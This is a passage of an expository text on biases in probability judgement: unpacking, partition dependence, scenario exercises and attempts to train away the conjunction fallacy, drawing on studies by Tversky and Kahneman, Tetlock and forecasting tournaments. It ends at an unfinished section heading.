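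The physicians' total was too high because each of them compared one specific outcome with a vague set of others. The researchers also tested whether people simply overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about. They asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his time in hospital, and half the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If the students had overestimated whatever the question mentioned, the total should have been well over 100%.

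Unpacking can also change people's decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. The text said that many diagnoses were possible, then named either sinusitis alone or sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Twenty percent of the students who saw only sinusitis named chose a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

Engineers meet the same problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, studied how a tree's layout affects people's estimates. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among its seven branches. Other mechanics saw the tree with three branches removed. They should have assigned all the breakdowns from the missing branches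 to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only half the correct amount. People who were not mechanics overlooked even more. Splitting one branch into two also increased its total share of the breakdowns.

Longer lists generally produce more subadditivity. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a survey in which participants judged the probabilities of different diagnoses for three medical cases. Their probabilities added up to more than 100% for both short and long lists of diagnoses, and the excess was larger for the long lists. This happened whether they answered in words, in numbers or on a scale with both.

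The Bayesian sampler, which assumes that people imagine a few cases and correct for having imagined so few, predicts this pattern without any change in support. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the excess grows with the number of parts, because people make the correction once for each part. In the simple version of the model, the judged probabilities of a complete set of outcomes add up to

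1 + (number of outcomes − 2) / (number of imagined cases + 2)

The total is 100% for two outcomes and 120% for four outcomes with eight imagined cases. The physicians would have had to imagine only about one patient each to reach their total of 164%, so small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The simple model also does not explain why the judged probability of a single event rises when its description lists examples, since the event's true probability is unchanged.

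### Examples that lower the estimate

Support theory originally assumed that unpacking can never reduce support. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that it can. They gave 162 students in England and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. A second group judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third judged how likely it was that she hates "horses or some other types of pets".

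Across all the problems, the average judgement was 56.2 for the packed descriptions, 57.3 for those with a likely example such as tarantulas, and 44.6 for those with an unlikely one such as horses. A child who hates horses does hate a type of pet, so mentioning horses should not have made the event seem less probable. Two other groups memorised word lists that included the same examples before judging the packed descriptions, and their averages were 55.1 and 55.0. The unlikely examples therefore had to be part of the question to lower the estimate, and having them in mind was not enough.

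Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, confirmed that listing typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, while listing untypical ones lowered it. They suggest that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone who reads "death from a disease" presumably thinks of common fatal diseases such as cancer. "Death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" directs attention to diseases that seem less likely causes of death, and "any other disease" does not fully bring the common ones back to mind. Because the listed examples replace the ones people would have thought of, an untypical example can also raise the estimate if it provides stronger support than the one it replaces.

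People might instead have misunderstood which event they were judging. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tried to prevent this by always stating the alternative, such as "as opposed to loving all pets". This wording is clear to a careful reader, but a hurried one may still have answered mainly about horses.

Another possible explanation is that people average the support for each example, so an extra example can lower the overall support, which could not happen if they added it up. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski cite a 1999 study in which people who had read about Linda found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". This mirrors the conjunction fallacy, since the second statement is true whenever the first is. The pattern did not appear when the question was about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest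 that people average when they judge by similarity and add when they judge by frequency.

In four experiments with 1,115 participants in total, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that varied examples produced higher probability estimates than similar ones. Participants judged an Italian businessman more likely to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". The researchers had matched the individual cities for how typical they were and how much support they provided, so the difference came from the combination.

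Even good examples can lower an estimate if readers do not need them. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details came easily to mind anyway. A long description is harder to take in than a short one, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman similarly observed that an obvious motive adds little to a story.

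### How many possibilities a question suggests

The wording of a question can affect estimates even when it lists no examples. People who know little about the possibilities often start by giving each one an equal probability, and the wording can change how many they count. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so each gets 50%. "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so Sunday gets about 14%. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the estimate depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

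Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies in which Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated the effect in 2003. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 603 Americans online. Both groups answered questions about the same events, but the wording suggested two possibilities to one group and more than two to the other.

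| Event | Average, two possibilities suggested | Average, more possibilities suggested | Equal share, more possibilities suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of next week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises the most of 30 companies | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The warmest day of next week is a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
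| An applicant gets a job offer | 60% | 48% | 10% |

The averages moved in the expected direction for all five events. In the weekday problem, estimates rose because more possibilities meant a larger equal share, since five of the seven days are weekdays. Ding and Feldman's main test found a reliable difference for every event except the one about IBM. A second test found none for lacrosse either. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003.

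In the replication, the wording did not affect people's choices. When they could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's shares rose the most, 21% of one group and 24% of the other chose the gamble. In the original study, 23% chose it after reading the wording that suggested two possibilities, and 11% after reading the other. Some of the original participants played for real money, whereas the choices in the replication were hypothetical, so the two studies are not fully comparable. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, but the result about choices is a reason not to assume that changing an estimate will change a decision.

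Participants in the job problem knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they had read part of a letter that called this applicant bright and hardworking but set in her ways. Both groups gave estimates far above 10%, so they may have relied too heavily on the letter, as people did with the sketches of engineers and lawyers. Even with this information, the wording changed the estimates by 12 percentage points.

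A tendency to give each option an equal share may also explain part of the doctors' answers about the actress. An equal share was 33% on the short list, which had three options, and 17% on the long list, which had six. The doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. But they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, so they did not just divide 100% by the number of options.

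### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sometimes try to make planners less sure of their expectations by having them imagine several futures and write a detailed story about how each could come about. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a discussion of Tetlock's results on the economics site Econlib, the probabilities they gave the outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%.

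The scenarios both unpacked and narrowed the event. A break-up could begin with Quebec leaving. The Atlantic provinces might then stay close to Ontario while Alberta turned to the United States. Each added step makes that story less probable, but the story is also one way for Canada to break up, and imagining it increases the support for a break-up in general. Tetlock describes the images as vivid and the plots as plausible, and says it becomes harder to keep other possibilities in mind.

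Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open to different ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected by the exercise. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss strange scenarios, which protected them. Foxes may be more easily affected because they are more willing to change their minds. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. That willingness is useful when experts are responding to real events, but imagining a story gives them no new evidence.

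The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This finding about accuracy depends on how just two topics turned out. If Canada had broken up, the experts who took that possibility more seriously would have had better forecasts, but the total of 158% would still have been a mistake.

Scaling the probabilities back to 100% would fix the total but could leave the individual estimates distorted, as these invented figures show:

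| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays as it is | 70% | 72% | 46% |
| Canada becomes a looser federation | 20% | 46% | 29% |
| Canada breaks up | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The scaled probabilities are consistent, but they make a break-up two and a half times as likely as before, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. The outcomes that gained most from the exercise keep much of their advantage. Collins describes in *Better forecasting* how later training in scenario methods taught forecasters that the probabilities of their options must add up to 100%.

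### Telling a correction from a new error

Someone who raises an estimate after reading a list of possible causes may be correcting an oversight or making a new mistake. The first check is whether the list includes a cause the person had overlooked. Suppose a forecaster gives a flood a 2% probability without considering burst dams. If the forecaster then judges that a burst dam has a 0.5% chance of causing a flood that would not otherwise happen, the estimate should rise to 2.5%. A rise to 3.9% would leave 1.4 percentage points unexplained. A forecaster who had already allowed for burst dams has no reason to change the estimate.

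This check depends on forecasters remembering which causes they considered the first time, and they may misremember. It is safer to write down the causes before making the first estimate, so that forecasters can see which items on a later list are new.

Describing the alternatives in as much detail as the event itself also helps. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare diagnoses at similar levels of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. They suggest that unpacking the alternatives may reduce overconfidence in a favoured diagnosis. An expert who has written three stories about the end of Canada could write three about how it stays together. This doesn't guarantee the right answer, because some stories may be more vivid than others, and nobody can say how many each side should have. If the estimate changes a lot when the forecaster groups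 the possibilities differently, it probably depends more on the grouping than on knowledge of the subject.

Records of similar cases are the best guide where they exist. The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates for all four outcomes were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so focusing on a single outcome had made their judgements worse. There was no such standard for checking the doctors' estimates in the actress's case. The long list probably helped doctors who had given appendicitis too little weight, but a list that split gastroenteritis into viral, bacterial and other forms might have raised the probability they gave to gastroenteritis instead.

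Unpacking could also help explain some conjunction errors, if mentioning an earthquake reminded people of a cause of floods that the group judging a flood alone had overlooked. To test this, a third group could judge "a flood caused by an earthquake or by anything else", which mentions the earthquake without narrowing the event. If the reminder explains the error, this group's estimate should be at least as high as the estimate for the earthquake and flood. If it is close to the estimate for a flood alone, the error must have another cause.

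## Does training reduce the error?

Training could reduce the error in three senses. People might stop ranking a conjunction above one of its parts when they see both statements, as in a direct test. They might give more consistent estimates when each person sees only one statement, as in an indirect test. Or their forecasts might become more accurate, which researchers can check only once the outcomes are known.

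Training that succeeds in one sense may not succeed in the others. A forecaster who has learned the conjunction rule can apply it to a list that includes both "a flood" and "an earthquake causing a flood". If the question mentions only the second event, the rule helps only if the forecaster thinks of the broader event unprompted. Even estimates that obey the rule may be badly wrong about the probability of a flood.

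### Courses in statistics

In their main 1983 study, Tversky and Kahneman compared three groups of students. The first had no background in statistics. The second, medical students and first-year graduate students in psychology and education, had taken at least one statistics course. The third, doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory. Each student ranked eight statements about Bill or Linda in a direct test, then took an indirect test about the other character.

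| | No statistics | At least one course | Several advanced courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors about Bill, direct test | 92% | 86% | 83% |
| Errors about Linda, direct test | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Average rank of "feminist bank teller", indirect test | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Average rank of "bank teller", indirect test | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

A lower rank means a statement was judged more probable, so all three groups made the conjunction error in the indirect test, where they had no occasion to use the rule. The direct test is more surprising, because most of the doctoral students broke the rule even though they must have known it and both statements were in the same list. Only 32 doctoral students judged each problem, so the slightly lower error rates in the last column could easily be due to chance.

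Education did seem to matter when the question made the relation between the statements obvious. Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 graduate students in the social sciences, all with credit for several statistics courses, to rate just the two statements about Linda from 1 to 9. The conjunction was rated higher by 36% of them, compared with 82% of the undergraduates who had answered the same question. The two groups gave "bank teller" similar average ratings, 3.8 and 3.5, but the conjunction averaged 3.5 among the graduate students and 5.6 among the undergraduates.

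Interviews suggested that, with only two statements to compare, students with and without training generally noticed that one included the other, but those without training did not realise that this settled the question. Tversky and Kahneman compare the untrained students to young children watching someone pour water into a taller, narrower glass. The children expect the amount to stay the same, but trust their eyes when the taller column looks like more. On this view, statistics courses teach students that the rule overrides their impression of Linda.

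Comparing graduate students with undergraduates cannot establish that the courses reduced the error, because students were not randomly assigned to graduate school. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to conjunction errors. The graduate students might therefore have done better even without the courses.

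### Teaching the conjunction rule

A short lesson is easier to study than a degree, because researchers can give it to some people and not to others. Agnoli and Krantz (1989), in *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, taught the conjunction rule with Venn diagrams, in which overlapping circles represent classes such as bank tellers and feminists. People who took the lesson then made the error on about 44% of problems, compared with about 73% for people who did not.

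Truong (2022), who reports these figures in *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem*, points out that the experiment had a weakness because Agnoli and Krantz had told people to apply what they had just learned. Their result therefore shows that people can use the rule when told to, but outside the laboratory nobody tells them that a question is about conjunctions.

Truong ran a new version of the experiment with 453 people aged 18 to 25. One group of 176 took the lesson, knew they would need it later, and got a reminder just before the Linda problem. Another 184 took the same lesson without being told what it was for, and the remaining 93 took no lesson. Truong put unrelated tasks between the lesson and the test, and hid the Linda problem among other reasoning questions. Before collecting data, Truong decided that an improvement of less than 15 percentage points would be too small to matter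 in practice. The lesson worked even for the people who did not know its purpose. This is better evidence of learning than the original result, although everyone took the lesson and the test in the same session.

People who scored higher on tests of reflection, cognitive ability and memory also did better on the Linda problem, whichever group they were in. This suggests that ability accounts for some of the graduate students' advantage.

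Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, studied whether a lesson changes people's first reactions or only helps them to correct those reactions. In one problem, Emery is 30, has studied robotics and likes AI. Participants chose the most probable of four descriptions:

1. a cashier
2. an international pop singer
3. a cashier and a cheerleader
4. a cashier and a computer hacker

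The first description is more probable, but the fourth is tempting because it fits Emery best. Participants answered each problem twice. They had five seconds for the first answer and also had to remember a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity for careful thought. They could take as long as they liked for the second answer.

After four such problems, all 100 participants solved three more without time pressure. After each of the three, 46 of them read an explanation of the correct answer, while the other 54 moved on. According to the explanation, "a cashier and a computer hacker" is the better match for Emery, but cashiers who are hackers are a subgroup of all cashiers, so there must be more cashiers. Everyone then solved four new problems. The table gives the average share of answers that avoided the error.

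| | First answer, before | First answer, after | Second answer, before | Second answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 16% | 60% | 5% | 63% |
| Without explanations | 15% | 18% | 10% | 14% |

Three short explanations greatly reduced the error on the direct test. Extra time alone did not help. Before the training, both groups did slightly worse without a time limit than with one. This may be because people in a hurry sometimes pick at random, and two of the four options avoid the error.

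Of the 46 people who read the explanations, 30 improved and 16 kept making the error. Of the 30 who improved, 26 mostly gave the right answer within the five seconds, and 4 usually needed the extra time. Boissin and colleagues conclude that training can give people correct intuitions, so they no longer have to correct wrong ones. The effect had lasted when they retested people from the trained group two months later.

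### Learning the rule or recognising the puzzle

People could also do well on these problems by learning a shortcut, such as avoiding any option that contains "and". Boissin and colleagues used four options partly to stop people from just choosing the shortest, but avoiding "and" still works. It rules out the last two descriptions of Emery, leaving cashier and pop singer, and cashier is the more plausible guess. The experiment also included easier problems in which the single statement fitted the description, and the correct answer to those had no "and" either. The shortcut takes very little thought, so it would explain the quick correct answers just as well as a new intuition would.

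A different choice of options could distinguish people who have understood the conjunction rule from those who have learned to distrust combinations. One could ask whether Emery is more likely to be an international pop singer or a cashier who owns a computer. The second is far more probable, and the conjunction rule doesn't apply because the combination doesn't include being a pop singer. People who had understood the rule would choose the cashier, while those who distrusted combinations would choose the pop singer.

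People who had read the lesson about conjunctions improved no more on other kinds of problem than people who had not. In one such problem, a researcher picks a person called Jo at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men. Jo is studying engineering, drinks beer and likes driving around with friends to loud music. Many people answer that Jo is a man, although Jo is probably a woman.

Boissin and colleagues also trained 50 other people to use base rates. Their share of correct answers to base-rate problems rose from 54% to 86%, compared with a rise from 60% to 70% among 51 people who solved the same problems without explanations. But the trained group improved no more than the others on conjunction problems, just as conjunction training had not helped with base-rate problems. Each person solved only one conjunction problem before the training and one after it, so the study could have missed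 a small benefit. Still, if either lesson had weakened the general habit of judging by resemblance, it should have helped with both kinds of problem. People seem instead to have learned how to solve only the kind they were taught.

Some statistical ideas carry over to new problems. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, briefly taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Afterwards, people used statistical reasoning more often and more skilfully on everyday problems. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, describe a later study in which people learned this law through examples from one of two subject areas. They did equally well in both areas immediately afterwards, but two weeks later they did better in the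 one they had studied.

Aczel and colleagues tried to overcome this by having students compare examples that looked different and work out the principle they shared. The training covered ten biases, but not the conjunction fallacy. Four weeks later, the trained students did better only on the tasks that tested statistical principles. A similar lesson on conjunctions could use a bank teller, a flood and a pair of dice, so that students could not rely on how a problem looks.

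The Linda problem is also famous, so some participants already know the answer. Researchers can exclude them, as Truong did in a second, stricter analysis of 280 of the participants. They can also write new problems without the word "and", like the one about an earthquake causing a flood.

Success on one familiar problem can be a poor guide to performance on others. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, an AI model designed to make quick choices between given options. It chose correctly in all 500 runs of a well-known conjunction problem and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version. In 30 further problems, 54% of its answers broke the conjunction rule; it was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. Imperatrice and colleagues note that these results do not prove that the model had memorised the original problem.

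### Games and videos

Longer training programmes deal with several biases at once. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two programmes for IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services. Their second experiment covered representativeness, anchoring and projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as we do. Of those who completed the laboratory session in Pittsburgh, 82 watched a half-hour video and 156 played a computer game for about an hour.

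The video explained each bias, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering base rates and alternative explanations. In the game, players had to clear their employer of a criminal charge, and their decisions revealed their biases. After each level they got feedback on their answers, and those who gave biased answers to the practice questions got more practice questions. The game also taught formal rules, including the conjunction rule.

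Participants took one version of a bias test before the training, another immediately afterwards and a third online 12 weeks later. Among those who played the game, the overall bias score fell by 32% immediately after training and was still 24% lower after 12 weeks. Among those who watched the video, the reductions were 26% and 19%.

Morewedge and colleagues report effect sizes for representativeness alone. An effect size compares the change in scores with how much scores vary, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. Immediately after training, the effect size was 1.51 for the game and 1.80 for the video. After 12 weeks, it was 1.05 for the game and 1.09 for the video. After adjusting for people's starting scores, the researchers found that the game had worked better than the video immediately after training, but not after 12 weeks.

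These are large improvements, but they may have little to do with conjunctions. The article reports one overall score for representativeness, without giving the number of conjunction problems. The score would still fall if people improved only on other mistakes the bias covers, such as ignoring base rates or trusting small samples. The result therefore can't be matched with certainty to any of the three senses of "reduced", although it is the best evidence that a single session can make people rely less on resemblance for months.

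There was also no untrained group, so some of the drop may have come from taking the test repeatedly. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, people who solved base-rate problems without explanations improved too, but only modestly, so practice is unlikely to account for all of the drop. Also, 46 of the 238 people did not complete the final test, and those who stayed may have been more interested than those who left.

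The game reduced people's own biases more than the video did, even though people who had watched the video were better at identifying biases in examples immediately after the training. They scored 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 63 for people who had played the game. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game reduced bias more because it gave players practice and personal feedback.

Clegg, McKernan and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Mitigation of Anchoring Bias, Projection Bias, and Representativeness Bias*, developed a similar game for the same three biases. They randomly assigned people to play it once, play it twice with a gap of 10 to 12 days, or watch a video. The game produced better results than the video. A separate research group then evaluated the game with its own test questions and confirmed the main finding. The developers had never seen these questions, so they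 could not have taught people to recognise them, even unintentionally. Again, the finding concerns the three biases, not conjunctions in particular.

The benefits of training do not always last. In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game*, Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016) found that a game and a slideshow both worked at first, but that their effects had faded after four weeks. People who learned the basic ideas from the slideshow and then practised them in the game did best at both times.

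The best sign that such training can help with realistic work concerns a different bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes a study in which business students who took the training tested by Morewedge and colleagues did better on a case study that often elicits this bias. Axt and To still consider it an open question whether training transfers to new situations. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for people who judge detailed scenarios.

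### Payment and discussion

Payment teaches people nothing, so if it reduces errors, they must already have known the rule and failed to use it. The same applies to thinking aloud and clearer wording. Results for conjunctions are mixed, since payment reduced errors in the experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) but not in the bets on die rolls. Aczel and colleagues' general explanation is that payment helps mainly with tasks that people already have the skills for, and otherwise may only make them apply the wrong strategy with more determination. That may be why it did not help with the die rolls, where few students seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other.

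Charness, Karni and Levin also let some people discuss the Linda problem before answering. This reduced errors further, and groups of three did better than pairs. Discussion could have this effect even if nobody's first impression changed. In this experiment, 58% of people who answered alone and without payment got it wrong. At that rate, all three members of a randomly chosen group would be wrong only about 20% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58). In the other 80% of groups, at least one person would start with the right answer and might persuade the rest.

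The calculation assumes that a member with the right answer always persuades the others. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students a written argument for each answer, most preferred the one based on resemblance. Discussion may work better than written arguments because people can answer objections. But a group's correct answer shows only that one member saw the point and the others went along. To find out whether the others had learned the rule, researchers would have to give each of them a new problem to solve alone.

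Like the lessons on the rule, payment and discussion affected direct tests, in which people compare two statements. A group that discusses only "an earthquake causing a flood" has no second statement to rank it against, so it can't notice a wrong ranking. Its members might talk about how rarely earthquakes cause floods, or they might make the story more vivid for one another.

### Training forecasters

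Testing the third sense of "reduced" requires forecasts about real events. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA ran four forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. Chang and colleagues, whose team took part, randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before.

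The tournaments measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62.

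In each of the four years, trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. The improvement was small, but it came from a single short course and lasted through a tournament of about nine months, on questions that experts consider very hard.

In the first year, the team compared two courses of about 45 minutes each, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Scenario training encouraged forecasters to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught forecasters to look for similar past cases, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect.

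The table gives average Brier scores in the first year for questions that were open for at least a month. Some forecasters worked alone, and others shared information and arguments in teams of up to 25.

| | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario training | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
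| Probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across the whole year, both courses improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Scenario training helped even though Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises had made experts' forecasts worse. Those exercises had led experts to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and the scenario course warned against this, which may explain the difference. But the course taught several things at once, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them helped.

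By the last week of a question, teamwork made a larger difference than either course. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. Mellers and colleagues attribute the teams' advantage to members sharing news, discussing their reasons and encouraging one another. Discussion helps differently in the Linda problem, where everyone has the same information and can only help each other reason about it.

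Neither tournament study isolates the conjunction error. Forecasters may have improved because they used base rates, became less confident or found better sources. Chang and colleagues call for research on which parts of the training worked and for which kinds of question. The Brier score also measures accuracy rather than consistency, so it can improve while the error remains. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a government will fall this year, and a 40% chance that it will lose a confidence vote and fall. The second estimate breaks the conjunction rule. If the government survives, the two forecasts score 0.18 and 0.32, an average of 0.25. A forecaster who had learned to expect less change might say 20% and 25%. The average score would improve to about 0.10, but the second estimate would still be higher than the first.

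Greater consistency can make the score worse. If the forecaster obeyed the rule by raising the first estimate to 40%, the average score would be 0.32.

A tournament could measure the error directly with a small change in design. Researchers could ask some trained forecasters how likely the government is to fall within the year, and others how likely it is to lose a confidence vote and then fall. They could do the same with untrained forecasters. If training reduces the error, trained forecasters' estimates for the longer story should exceed those for the shorter one by less, or not at all. Nobody would see both questions, so forecasters could not avoid the error by recognising the puzzle. Researchers could also score every forecast at the end of the year to see whether the more consistent group was also more accurate.

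## Questioning a scenario detail by detail

A forecaster who reads only "an earthquake causing a flood" has no broader statement to compare it with, so knowing the conjunction rule may not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a remedy in *Burdensome Details*, a 2007 essay on LessWrong. He advises readers to notice every "and" in a story, ask how anyone could know the detail that follows it, and lower their estimate of the story's probability, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true.

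The essay uses a study of professional forecasters in Istanbul as an example. No forecaster saw both the question about a break in diplomatic relations and the one that added an invasion of Poland, so learning to spot the catch in the Linda problem would not have helped them. Yudkowsky thinks they should have recoiled from the word "and" and cut their estimates to a quarter or less. Listing reasons why relations could break down might also have helped, since the shorter question covered a break for any reason.

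Another example is the theory that universes reproduce through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture. Evidence that universes reproduce would not show that they do it through black holes, or that anyone makes the black holes on purpose. If a futurist predicts that China will reject an arms-control agreement and start an arms race in nanotechnology, Yudkowsky asks why it has to be China.

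A scenario can add a detail without using the word "and", so looking for that word is not enough. The earthquake "causing" a flood and the man who killed an employee "to prevent him from talking" are both examples. Some details make a claim easier to check. A reader's comment on *Burdensome Details* gives the example of a very long number. It is hard to find out whether the number has a factor that begins with 2, but easy to test a particular one that someone names. If that one divides the number, we should also be more confident in the general claim.

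### How much does a detail cost?

We have to consider the rest of the story to judge a detail's probability, though not to ask how anyone knows it. Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows the difficulty. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky recommends measuring the absurdity of each claim in bits, where every bit halves the probability, and adding the bits. Support for unwed mothers might count as 4 bits and the cuts as 1 bit, for a total of 5 bits, or a probability of 1 in 32.

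This is correct if the cuts have a probability of one half given that Reagan supports unwed mothers. But another reader suggested that Reagan might offer such support only in a deal to get the cuts. In that case the cuts add almost no bits, and the total stays close to 4 bits, or a probability of 1 in 16. A detail can never make the story more probable, but some details lower its probability very little.

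A fixed penalty can't be right for every story. Yudkowsky's factor of four comes from the Polish problem, where the average estimate for the longer story was 3.4 times the estimate for the break alone. The ratio was only 1.6 in the oil problem and 1.4 in the flood problem.

These ratios also understate the necessary correction, as Tversky and Kahneman explain with their seven-letter words. People's estimates for words ending in "-ing" were about three times as high as for words with "n" in sixth place. Dividing the higher estimate by three would only make the two equal. Someone who thinks half of the words with "n" in sixth place end in "-ing" would have to change the ratio by a factor of six.

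Someone who sees only one statement doesn't know the ratio. A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, objects that a forecaster in Istanbul could not have known what estimate he would have given for the other statement, or which of the two would have been wrong. Another reader proposes judging each elementary claim separately. This makes a standard discount unnecessary, as long as the forecaster judges each claim assuming the others are true.

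### Estimating the parts first

Tversky and Kahneman tested part of this approach with their heart-attack survey, in which 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. They then asked some students to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination, and asked some to give numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages.

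| Questions | Errors with percentages | Errors with numbers out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, then the combination | 65% of 147 students | 25% of 117 students |
| Heart attack and over 55, then the combination | 31% of 159 students | 11% of 360 students |

Each change helped, and the two together almost eliminated the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to see how two groups of men overlap than how two properties combine. They had less success reducing the error in the Linda problem with bets, arguments and clearer wording. They conclude that breaking a question into parts gives "some protection", but that outside random sampling people still have to judge the parts by intuition.

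The experiment was a direct test, in which all of these students judged both the combination and one of its parts. It therefore does not show that using numbers out of 100 helps someone who sees only the combination. In the 2021 replication, separate groups still gave higher numbers for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Estimating the parts is more promising, because it gives people who see only the full story something to compare it with.

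Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) found no such benefit among doctors. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* surveyed 215 specialists about outcomes that required two steps. Some obstetricians read about a labour in which the baby was coming brow first. They estimated the chance of a successful vaginal delivery, then the chance that the baby would turn to a suitable position, and then the chance of a vaginal delivery from that position. They could not change earlier answers. A separate group estimated the two steps before the overall chance, an order that Arkes and colleagues expected to reduce the error.

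Lung specialists answered similar questions about a patient with a lung nodule. They estimated the chance that a biopsy would reveal cancer, then the chance that the nodule was cancerous and, if it was, the chance that a biopsy would detect the cancer.

| | Obstetricians, overall chance first | Obstetricians, steps first | Lung specialists, overall chance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 67 | 64 | 84 |
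| Overall chance higher than both steps | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Other errors | 46 | 42 | 54 |
| Share of doctors who made an error | 74.6% | 70.3% | 86.9% |
| Average excess over the product of the two steps | 12.8 points | 18.0 points | 19.8 points |

The error rate was 4.3 percentage points lower among the obstetricians who estimated the steps first, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .72). Only one doctor in the three surveys gave an overall chance that exactly equalled the product of the chances for each step. Arkes and colleagues conclude that the doctors either did not know that they should multiply the chances or did not recognise that this applied here.

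### Why the students improved and the doctors did not

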